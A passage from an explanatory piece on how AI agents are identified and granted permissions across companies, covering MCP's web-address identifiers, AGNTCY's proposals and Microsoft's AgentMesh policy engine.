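Normally, the restaurant group would have to register its agent with each supplier's login server, and often exchange a secret with it. The method MCP recommends avoids this by using a web address as the agent's identifier. The supplier's server can find the agent's public key and other details at that address. As AGNTCY explains, this ties the identity to a domain that somebody demonstrably controls.

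Microsoft's AgentMesh, part of a toolkit for governing agents, also builds on workload identities, using SPIFFE. It was in public preview when Zou and colleagues reviewed it. They point out that it enforces permissions through a policy engine, so a rule that accidentally allowed every tool would take effect immediately.

Firms can already verify an agent's identity across company boundaries and control which tools it may call. Limits on a single delegated task are less developed. AGNTCY lists three missing pieces: a standard way for an A2A request to name the operation it wants, a link between a person's approval and the paused task, and a format for the resulting permission. Its working group is designing the permission format. Its proposal for naming the operation includes a rule that a caller's declaration can only reduce what the caller may do, so that an agent can't gain permissions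 just by claiming them.
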